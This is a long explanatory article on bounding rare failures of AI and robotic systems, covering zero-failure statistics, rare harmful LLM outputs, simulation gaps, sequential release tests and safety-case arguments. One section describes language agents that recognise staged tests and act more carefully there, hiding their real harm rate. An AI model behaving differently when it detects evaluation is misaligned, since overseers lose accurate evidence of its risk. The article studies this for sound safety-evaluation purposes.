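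Even rewording a request can change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite.

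Developers can reduce this mismatch by testing new models on past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the estimated rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rates, but that the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a day of a billion messages.

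The failure rate per trial is less useful when users search for failures. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts a lower bound on how many answers a model will generate for a given prompt before an unsafe one appears. An attacker who also changes the prompt can succeed sooner, as the adaptive attacks on the defended Gemma model did.

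A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the arm touches someone on run 2,500 and the supplier fixes the cause, the count for the repaired arm starts again from zero. This is reasonable if the fix works, but repeated restarts can produce a clean result by luck. If none of the fixes helps and the true rate stays at 0.1%, each new series of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of being clean, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such series will be clean.

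The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests 20 configurations and reports only the best. If every configuration has a true failure rate of 0.6% and gets 500 trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no failures. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen configuration again on fresh trials, or can correct for it by dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 configurations. The correction raises the upper limit on the failure rate for each result without failures from 0.6% to 1.2%. A reader can't make it without knowing how many configurations the developer tried.

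### Estimating failures too rare to count

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by making harmful answers more common in a way they can correct for. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the original and 0.1 under the unsafe version. It should appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version, with a weight of 0.001 each time. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers 0.0001. By contrast, 500 samples from the original would contain no such answer 95% of the time.

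The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answers. It therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000 but does not check the much smaller ones that Angell and colleagues also report, such as five in a trillion for one request to the Phi-4 model. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful.

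In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text. Their program uses the model's activations to explore the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. When the text along a path becomes harmful, the program adds that path's probability to a running total. Harmful paths it has not found could only increase the total, so the true probability is at least that high. If the activations guide the search poorly, the bound is still valid but can be less informative.

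In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed ordinary sampling and a tree search 1,000 tokens each. At one setting, sampling produced no harmful answers, which put an upper limit of 4.9% on the probability of one. The tree search gave a proven lower limit of about 6 in 10 million. The true probability could lie anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of more than 80,000. The upper limit is so high partly because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 73 complete answers.

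A positive lower bound disproves a claim that the model never produces harm, but a low lower bound does not show that the model is safe. The disproof also depends on how harm is defined. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. One answer that counted as harmful warned that hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi was illegal and then named Scapy, a general networking package.

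A proved upper bound is harder to get, because a verification program must treat every unexplored branch as a possible violation. *Beaver*, which describes such a program (unrelated to the Beaver language model), reports bounds proved without sampling, for constraints that a program can check as the text grows.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how the worst prompt's probability of producing a target behaviour will change as the number of prompts grows. They estimate this probability for each test prompt, fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it. The line implies that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. For example, if the highest probability were 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent would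 have halved, so the forecast would be 10^−2 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 among 100,000.

In tests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful output, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

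In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, looks for similar prompts with results at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, for excessively long answers and ten of those for repetitive text, and obtained estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use, because the prompts were built from random points in another model's representation of words.

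### When a proof replaces counting

Counting failures is unnecessary when a proof covers the event that matters and someone can check the proof's assumptions by inspection. If the parser is correct, a grammar mask makes invalid syntax impossible, so observing a million valid outputs adds no assurance. If a program rejects every plan with a waypoint closer than 10 cm to a detected person, nobody needs to estimate how often accepted plans break that rule.

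For contact with people, the proof rests on three assumptions, about detection, tracking error and response time, which still have to be tested by counting failures. Showing that the sensors miss a person in fewer than one approach in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, as many as showing the same limit for contacts directly. With a learned constraint, the failures to count are the classifier's mistakes.

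Counting missed people instead of burns can still save work. The supplier can test the sensors on recordings without putting anyone near the arm, and misses are more common than injuries. If one miss in ten leads to a burn, limiting misses to one in 1,000 approaches limits the burns they cause to one in 10,000. Testing for burns directly would take 30,000 approaches without a burn. However, the supplier would also need evidence for the one-in-ten figure.

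*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits for several assumptions compounds their pessimism. If each of the arm's three assumptions passes 3,000 independent trials, the 95% limit on each failure rate is about 0.1%. The 95% limit on the total is also about 0.1%, but adding the three limits gives 0.3%. That sum is too pessimistic because, if all three failure rates were really 0.1%, the chance of three clean tests would be only one in 8,000.

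Those three tests take 9,000 trials. Testing the whole arm 3,000 times gives the same limit and can also reveal failures nobody listed, such as a loose cable that catches on someone's sleeve. Testing the assumptions separately is therefore worthwhile mainly when those trials are cheaper or safer, or when the assumptions fail more often than the arm causes harm.

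## Judging what a simulated test says about the real system

Simulated trials are much faster and safer than real ones. One arm would need about 410 years to complete the 3 million contact-free approaches needed to support a claim of at most one contact per million. If 1,000 copies of a simulator each completed an approach every ten seconds, they would finish in about eight hours, and nobody could get hurt. But the resulting upper limit on the contact rate would apply only to a simulated arm and simulated people. To apply it to a real kitchen, the supplier has to know the simulation gap, which is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does.

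### Four kinds of simulated test

A physics simulator uses equations for mass, force, friction and contact to calculate how objects move. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists common sources of error: unrealistic lighting and textures, inaccurate contact between objects, and wrong values for quantities such as friction. The simulator also leaves out anything its builders didn't put in, such as a dog or a wet floor.

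A learned world model learns from recorded examples to predict what will happen, instead of calculating it from equations. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras will show, given real starting images and the robot's planned positions. The robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, responds to the generated images as if they came from the cameras. Learning from examples makes it easier to include soft objects and liquids, which are hard to simulate with equations. But nothing forces the video to obey the laws of physics. In one example, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

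Developers test language agents (language models that act through software tools) in simulated software environments. An environment might contain a copy of a shop's order system, an invented inbox and a bank account with no money in it. The commands and error messages can match the real software exactly, but the environment usually lacks the rest of the organisation, such as years of untidy records or a colleague who would question a strange payment.

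A simulated user is a second language model that plays the part of a person. It can ask for a refund, change its mind and complain, thousands of times an hour. Its messages depend on its training and instructions, so it may describe a problem more clearly than a frightened or confused person would. The test also leaves out what people do after the conversation. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose during the test, no patient takes it, so someone has to judge how much harm the advice would have caused.

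### What simulation does well

Simulation can test situations that are too dangerous to stage with real people. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) describes exhaustive real-world testing of self-driving cars as costly, impractical and dangerous, and recommends simulation for rare and critical situations.

A simulated test can also find failures that the developer did not expect. Choromanski and colleagues generated tabletop scenes containing hazards and ran a robot policy in them. They kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction, and where something was ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes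 with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This shows that the method can find real faults, but not how often its warnings are right, because the researchers do not report how many simulated dangers failed to reappear.

A simulator can help compare versions of a robot policy even when its predicted success rates are wrong. Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second run, either recorded on the real robot or generated by a video model, and marked it as a success or a failure. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

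The researchers then tested the best version with small or large soft toys added to the scene, a different background, or an unfamiliar object to handle. For the simulation they edited the images, and for the real tests they recreated the edited scenes on the table. In both the simulated and real tests, the toys reduced performance least and the unfamiliar object reduced it most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising straight line.

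Correlation does not measure whether the predicted success rates are right. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a correlation of 1, but would predict 45% for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. Choromanski and colleagues also report a ranking error of 0.06. For each condition, they found the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator misordered relative to it, then averaged these differences. Suppose a simulator swaps two conditions with real success rates of 60% and 66%, and orders two others correctly. The four errors are 0.06, 0.06, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.03. A low score means that the simulator mostly misorders conditions with similar real success rates.

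None of this provides a real-world failure rate. Badithela and colleagues say that, because of the simulation gap, simulated results alone cannot support rigorous statistical conclusions about the real world. The video model erred on the cautious side, but another simulator could just as easily be too optimistic.

### Simulated failures and simulated successes

A simulated failure gives the supplier something specific to check. If the simulated arm hits someone who reaches across from the left, an engineer can test the real arm by repeating the movement with a padded dummy. If the real arm stops in time, the supplier has spent an afternoon and found a fault in the simulator.

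A simulated success doesn't offer such a starting point. The arm may have avoided the person because it planned well, or because the simulated person moved too predictably or the simulated camera never had glare. Any error in the simulator may have contributed to the success, including errors nobody has noticed.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked both kinds of result. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. The researchers then repeated representative cases on the track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

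| Result in simulation | Same result on the track | Different result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Safe | 93.3% | 6.7% |

In one of the unsafe cases, the real car hit the dummy. The 37.5% that turned out to be safe took up some track time but could not hurt anyone. The 6.7% are more worrying because a developer who relied on the simulator would have approved them.

The percentages could come from counts as small as 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If 15 cases were safe in simulation, the 95% interval for the share that are unsafe in reality would run from 0.2% to 32%. The researchers also chose the cases to represent different kinds of behaviour, not at random, and all involved the same junction and pedestrian. The 6.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often a simulator would wrongly approve a car's behaviour in ordinary traffic.

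### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, runs the same robot task in both settings, and measures the average difference:

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated kitchens. The supplier also builds 50 other kitchens, chosen from the same range, in both the simulator and the laboratory. The robot succeeds in 44 of the simulated versions and 40 of the real ones. The real success rate is 8 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate for real kitchens is 82%.

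How precise that estimate is depends on whether the simulator gets individual trials right. Here are two simulators with the same totals.

| Result of a pair | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 40 | 34 |
| Simulated success, real failure | 4 | 10 |
| Simulated failure, real success | 0 | 6 |
| Failure in both | 6 | 0 |

The standard error of the estimate, a measure of its typical error, is about 4 percentage points with simulator A, 8 with simulator B, and 6 with only the 50 real trials. Simulator A therefore helps, but the supplier would do better to ignore simulator B. Both simulators have the same average error, so comparing their average errors would not show which one was useful.

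In experiments with two robot policies, Badithela and colleagues set equally tight limits on average performance with about 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials. The guarantee holds only if the real test environments are a random sample of those the claim covers, so tests in fifty tidy laboratory kitchens could not correct a simulator's predictions for cluttered homes.

Simulation may not reduce the number of real trials needed when failures are rare. Suppose 3,000 paired trials produce no failures, either in simulation or in the real system. A simulator that always predicted success could give the same result even if the real failure rate were 0.1%, so any method that doesn't assume the simulator is accurate has to allow for that possibility. The 95% upper limit on the real failure rate stays at about 0.1%, however many more successful simulated runs the supplier adds.

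### Bounding the gap between two models

Another approach is to bound the gap in advance and design a controller that can tolerate it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for the gap between a simple mathematical model of a robot and a more detailed simulator.

Let x be the robot's state, such as its position and direction, and let u be a command. The model predicts the next state, f(x, u). The simulator includes random noise, w, so its next state, g(x, u, w), varies between runs. A stochastic simulation-gap function, γ, is a limit that satisfies

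|average of g(x, u, w) over the noise − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and command, with a separate limit for each component of the state.

To find γ, the software samples states closely enough that every possible state is near a sample. It tries each command at each sample, running the simulator many times to average out the noise, and fits a function that covers the measured differences. It then adds one margin for the limited number of runs and another for states between the samples. These margins depend on the noise having limited variance and the next state changing smoothly with the starting state. The controller then treats any error up to γ as a disturbance it must withstand.

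In the main test, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With an earlier gap function that ignored noise, 44 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, compared with none with the new one. All the runs began from the same position, so the result puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the collision rate from that position.

Sangeerth and colleagues used Gazebo, a physics simulator, to represent the real world instead of testing a physical robot, and they assume that it closely resembles reality. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) made a similar comparison between a mathematical model and simulators, using a neural network to represent the gap. These methods can show that a controller designed for a simple model will work in a better one. Measuring the gap between the better model and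 a real kitchen still requires tests in a kitchen.

The 2026 guarantee also covers only the robot's average path. If 90% of runs pass 12 cm clear of an obstacle and the other 10% would end 8 cm inside it, the average clearance is 10 cm, even though one run in ten collides. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to extend their method to the robot's actual path.

The paper's published values do not fully support its reported confidence of 95.95%. The formula for the chance of error divides the variance limit by the squared margin times the number of runs. For the robot's position along one axis, the published values give 0.007 / (0.01² × 1,000) = 0.07, but the paper reports 0.0028. Recalculating all the terms this way reduces the overall confidence to about 57%.

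The size of the gap is also puzzling, because the published γ allows a position error of about 0.112 per step, while the robot can move at most 0.01 per step at full speed. If an error that large occurred in the worst direction at each step, no controller could guarantee that the robot would reach its target. The 1,000 clean runs are evidence that the controller works in Gazebo, but the theorem does not explain them with these numbers.

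### Releasing a new policy without trusting the simulator

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train a new policy in a simulator. To decide whether that policy is safe, they use a method called Dejavu, which relies on records of an older policy already operating safely rather than on the simulator.

Suppose the arm's current policy moves fast near people in 20% of approaches and slowly in the other 80%. The safety cost averages 0.05 for fast approaches and 0.01 for slow ones. A candidate policy would move fast in 30% of approaches. The supplier can estimate the candidate's average safety cost by weighting each recorded fast approach by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 and each slow one by 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

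| | Share of records | Average cost | Weight | Contribution to the candidate's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Slow | 80% | 0.01 | 0.875 | 0.007 |

The current policy's average cost is 0.018, and the candidate's is estimated at 0.022. If the limit is 0.02, the supplier can reject the candidate without running it near a person. When a run involves many decisions, the software multiplies their weights.

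The estimate also needs an upper confidence limit, which Dejavu obtains from an imaginary series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below some value m. After a run with weighted cost Y, the software multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (m − Y)

where λ sets the size of the bet and depends only on earlier runs. Low costs increase the money and high costs reduce it. If the true average were m or higher, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the average is below m. The supplier can check after every run and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing this with an ordinary 95% interval would raise the chance of a false pass above its stated level.

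A company that keeps updating its policy will run many tests, and a 5% risk in each would soon add up. Dejavu divides a fixed risk budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. It can also reuse a successful test's share for later tests. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the original policy was unsafe. Dejavu therefore guarantees at most a 10% chance that any policy ever released exceeds the cost limit.

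This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. A poor simulator may produce candidates that seem well below the limit in simulation but are close to or above it in real use. Candidates close to the limit need more real data to pass. When random variation between runs is the main difficulty, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A candidate above the limit should fail, except with the small probability of error that the budget allows.

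The guarantee does depend on other assumptions:

- The recorded runs are independent, and the real environment does not change.
- Costs and cumulative weights have known maximum values.
- Nobody trains or selects the candidate using the current policy's real data.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed its own test on real data.

A household that gets a dog or rearranges its kitchen breaks the first assumption. Tangri and Calliess name changing conditions as a limitation.

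"Safe" here means that the average cost, with later costs counting for less, is within a set limit. In one benchmark, a simulated character crosses a frozen lake and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an icy tile. The limit is 1.4, so a policy can average more than one such step per run and still count as safe. In the other benchmarks, a running robot has a speed limit and another robot has to avoid marked areas.

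In all three benchmarks, the "real" environment was a second simulator that the researchers had deliberately made different from the first, for example by making its motors 10 to 30% stronger. Over 20 repetitions of each benchmark, Dejavu met its safety target and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit. Twenty repetitions cannot confirm the 10% guarantee, since even 20 without a violation would leave an upper limit of 14% on the violation rate.

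The experiments also did not meet the assumption about weights. Dejavu cuts off weights above a chosen maximum, which can make a candidate's estimated cost too low. If the assumption held, the average weight after this cut would be 1. It was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the robot avoiding marked areas and 0.98 on the frozen lake. If the shortfall for the running robot were the same at every step, the paper's formula would allow the estimated cost to be up to 20 too low, while the limit was 5. The actual error may have been much smaller, but the evidence that the released policies were safe comes mainly from separate test runs in the second simulator, not from the theorem.

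The method uses a lot of data. For the running robot, it took an average of 9.57 million steps, or about 9,600 full-length runs. Collecting that many approaches with the home arm would take about 16 months.

### A collision after a successful check

Physical trials can expose errors that a second simulator may not reproduce. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) built a kitchen robot that follows spoken-style instructions such as "Pour the water into the cup on the right." The language model Claude Sonnet 4 identifies the task and the objects. Software rejects any command with a missing field, an out-of-range value or an object that is not in the scene.

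A motion planner then checks the safety of the whole movement by simulating it in a three-dimensional model of the table. The planner builds this model from camera data, using simple cylinders for the objects. Only movements that the arm can perform without a collision in the model go to the real robot.

The robot completed 29 of 40 pouring trials, ranging from eight out of ten in the simplest scene to six out of ten in the most cluttered. A fixed script completed 20 of 40, and one out of ten in the cluttered scene. A failed trial was not necessarily an accident, because sometimes the planner found no acceptable movement and the robot did no harm. When the researchers stopped the system from trying again after such failures, its success rate fell from 72.5% to 25%, although the collision check stayed the same.

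In another ten trials, the robot had to put fruit in a bowl, and it succeeded nine times. In the other trial, the system misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, and the robot hit something as it reached for the fruit. The movement had passed the check because it was free of collisions in the model. Repeating the check would have given the same result, since the model represented the table incorrectly.

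One collision in ten trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the collision rate, so the experiment provides only a very rough estimate of how often collisions happen. But the way the collision happened suggests some remedies. The designers could make the robot keep further away from objects near the edge of the camera's view, or add a second camera. They could also let the robot correct itself while moving, which Hong and colleagues list as future work. An extra margin based on the average position error would be too small, because the largest errors occurred in clutter and when objects partly hid one another.

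### Language agents that recognise a test

Unlike a conventional robot controller, a language agent can detect from the text it reads that it is being tested, and can change its behavior in response. A staged environment may contain clues such as an invented company with an implausible name, an inbox with only six messages, or a customer who writes in perfect paragraphs. If the agent is more careful when it detects such clues, the test will make it look safer than it is, even if every software tool works as it would in real use.

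Suppose an agent recognises 900 of 1,000 staged tasks as tests and does nothing harmful in them. It acts harmfully in 2% of the other 100, which makes two harmful actions in 1,000 tasks, a rate of 0.2%. If nothing in real tasks makes the agent think it is being tested, it will act harmfully in 2% of them, ten times the measured rate. Running a million staged tasks would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

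Recognizing a test can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is, because it might treat the scenario as fiction and take a step it would avoid with a real customer. A harmful action in a test is still worth investigating, but the developer should check whether it also occurs in a more convincing setting.

Researchers can measure how much recognizing a test affects an agent's behavior by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test. If the rate of harmful actions changes, the original result depended partly on recognition. If it stays the same, the agent may still be responding to clues that nobody thought to remove. Asking the agent whether it is in a test is also inconclusive, because its answer may not reflect what influenced its actions.

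Real tasks contain fewer artificial clues than simulated ones. Williams and colleagues use this advantage by having a new model continue past conversations. Their method is harder to apply to agents, because a recording contains only the software's responses to the old agent's actions. Once the new agent acts differently, the test environment has to simulate the next response.

A staged environment also has to stay separate from real systems. A simulated arm cannot affect anything outside its simulator, but a language agent may use the same commands in a test as in real work. If testers accidentally leave a connection to real systems open, an agent told to attack an invented company could attack a real one instead. Telling the agent that all its targets are simulated would not prevent this, and could make it less likely to stop.

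The people running such a test therefore need controls that work whatever the agent does, and records that would reveal a breach. They should also report who checked the separation and whether the agent reached anything outside the test environment. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the results come from the staged environment alone or from a mix of staged and real systems.

### The people a real detector misses

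The supplier of the home arm now runs a million approaches in a physics simulator. The simulator passes each person's exact position to the filter, so the simulated detector never misses anyone. No contacts occur, which gives an upper limit of about three contacts per million approaches, or 0.02 contacts a year for one household.

Suppose that the real detector misses the person in 1 approach in 200. The arm makes 7,300 approaches a year, so

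7,300 / 200 = 36.5

and in about 37 approaches a year, the constraint does not protect the person, although every plan still satisfies it. If one miss in ten ends in a minor burn, as before, the household can expect 3.65 burns a year, against its limit of 0.1.

A fairly small real test would probably reveal this problem, but more simulated approaches would not. With a miss rate of 1 in 200, about 600 independent real approaches give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Recordings of people in different kitchens are enough for this test.

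The supplier can then add the misses to the simulator. A million simulated approaches would include about 5,000 in which the detector misses the person, enough to compare a slower arm with a softer gripper or a second camera. The simulated misses must have realistic causes. If the detector loses a person for one video frame, it may find them again before the arm has moved far. But the detector may miss a child behind a chair in every frame until the arm arrives. A simulator that scattered missed frames at random would almost never produce the second kind of miss.

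## Building the argument from a satisfied constraint to a safe system

Once the simulator includes realistic misses, the supplier can estimate how many burns a slower arm or a second camera would prevent. A household deciding whether to let the arm into its kitchen also needs an argument that leads from the satisfied constraint to a conclusion about people's safety.

### Four steps beyond the constraint

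The arm can hurt someone in two ways. It can keep the required distance and still cause harm, for instance by dropping a cup that splashes hot tea over someone's feet. It can also come too close because something the proof assumed was false. The number that matters to the household is therefore

harms a year = harms with the distance kept + harms with the distance broken

A constraint method reduces only the second part of this sum, and only while its assumptions hold. The supplier still has to ensure four things. First, the specification must cover the hazards, which requires looking for harms, such as the splash, that no distance rule prevents. Second, the sensors and software must supply what the proof assumes, including people's positions. Third, the people at risk, or someone they trust, must accept the remaining risk. Fourth, all of this must stay true after the joints wear, the software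 changes or a baby learns to crawl.

A strong result in one step of the argument cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, even a perfect safety filter cannot protect a person the camera doesn't detect.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, the supplier writes these steps down so that someone else can check them. Many safety cases divide the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues describe evidence as something that establishes a fact, such as a test log, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to a claim.

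Suppose the evidence is that the arm's sensors missed 15 people in 3,000 recorded approaches, and the claim is that they will miss fewer than 1% of people in a particular kitchen. The argument is that the recordings are a fair sample of approaches in that kitchen. If the supplier made the recordings in a showroom, the claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate.

Lee and colleagues sort claims by what the system's safety depends on. Their main types look like this when applied to the arm.

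| Type of claim | Example for the arm |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The arm is acceptably safe for fetching cups in this home |
| Marginal | The arm causes no more burns than last year's model |
| Constrained | The arm is safe in a lit kitchen with only adults present |
| Envelope-constrained | The arm is safe within tested limits, and stops when it detects that it has left them |
| Control-based | The motors cannot move the arm faster than a set speed |
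| Intrinsic | The model that plans the movements refuses to aim at a face |

The last two rows differ in where the limit comes from. An intrinsic claim relies on what the model learned, so the evidence has to come from attempts to make the model misbehave. A control-based claim relies on something outside the model, which an engineer can inspect. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as control-based when a filter or other added software produces it, so most constraint methods support control-based claims.

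Of these templates, the envelope-constrained claim is the closest to an argument that rests on a constraint. A barrier filter can help keep the arm inside the envelope, which is the range of conditions in which the arm has been validated. The supplier still has to do that validation, detect when the arm leaves the envelope and provide a safe state to move to. Lee and colleagues also cite templates for safety monitors in autonomous systems and a safety case for safeguards against the misuse of language models. That case relies on descriptions of likely attackers, attempted attacks and plans for responding to incidents, as well as the safeguards themselves.

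A case can have every part of the structure and still lack a premise that its conclusion needs. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a system for evaluating documents has four layers: policy, testing, access control and monitoring. Each layer meets its own criterion, such as a success rate above 95% in fairness and robustness tests, and the example's conclusion is that the system is safe. That conclusion also requires the four criteria together to keep the risk acceptable. Nearly one test in 20 can fail under the 95% criterion, and the example does not connect those failures to any amount of harm.

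### From the weakest claim to the strongest

Claims about a constrained system can be ordered by how much they establish about harm.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the constraint method supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations than a baseline | The same tasks with and without the method | No, someone has to run a fair comparison |
| A measured violation rate under test conditions | Independent trials and a reliable checker | No, someone has to run the trials |
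| A proved property of the output | A proof, and code that meets its assumptions | Yes, if the code enforces the property exactly |
| A bounded risk in stated operating conditions | Limits on how often each assumption fails and how often failures cause harm | No |
| Acceptable safety in use | A bounded risk, a limit accepted by those affected, and continued monitoring | No |

A large improvement over a baseline can still leave a great deal of harm. A filter that reduces violations from 200 to 20 in every 1,000 plans prevents 90% of them, but at 7,300 approaches a year, the household would still get 146 plans that break the rule.

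A proof is stronger than a measured rate only when both concern the same property. The statement "at most one approach in 1,000 ended in contact" is more useful to a parent than a proof that the arm's path never bends too sharply. Researchers who call a method "provably safe" have often established the third claim in the table, while readers may think they mean the fifth. Getting from the third claim to the fifth requires all the measurements of sensors, people and injuries, and a decision about acceptable risk.

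### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to extend proof from a model's output to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

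The argument includes a world model because most harms are effects of a system's outputs on the world. Without that model, a developer can prove only how the outputs relate to the system's inputs. The arm's filter has this limit, because its theorem covers only planned waypoints.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The history of bridges is good evidence for using theory as well as trials, but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers also rely on measurements of materials and generous safety margins.

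The proposal covers methods of very different strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, and the video model used to test robot policies is roughly at this level. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models verified against the laws of physics are at level 4. On a similar scale for specifications, the arm's distance rule is near level 4 of 7, since it is a formula that uses a neural network to determine what counts as a person.

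Critics doubt that anyone can model the world, or define harm, well enough for strong guarantees. A proof applies to symbols, while a self-driving car or kitchen robot acts among people and has imperfect sensor data about their number, position and intentions. The problem is worse for harms such as a dangerous new virus, because the world model would have to predict what happens inside human bodies. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and supports a range of approaches, but says the claims made for it in many papers are too strong.

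Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic, and that "harm" has disputed borderline cases. But they give three replies to the charge that the world is too complex.

Their first reply is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

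(1 − ε)^n

The formula shows how demanding the requirement is. If the arm's world model is wrong in at most one approach in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of a year without a violation is only 48%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 726,000. The supplier would need more than two million approaches without an error to establish that rate by counting, so the proof would not remove the need for tests.

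For people's behaviour, they suggest that the model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and the verifier can check each possibility. The arm's allowance for someone walking towards it at 1 m/s is a small example. The approach works well when the list is short. If the list included people moving at any speed, the arm could never safely move near them.

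They also argue that the existence of an AI system powerful enough to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because such a system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every relevant effect of every permitted action.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write down the assumptions, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee will be strong.

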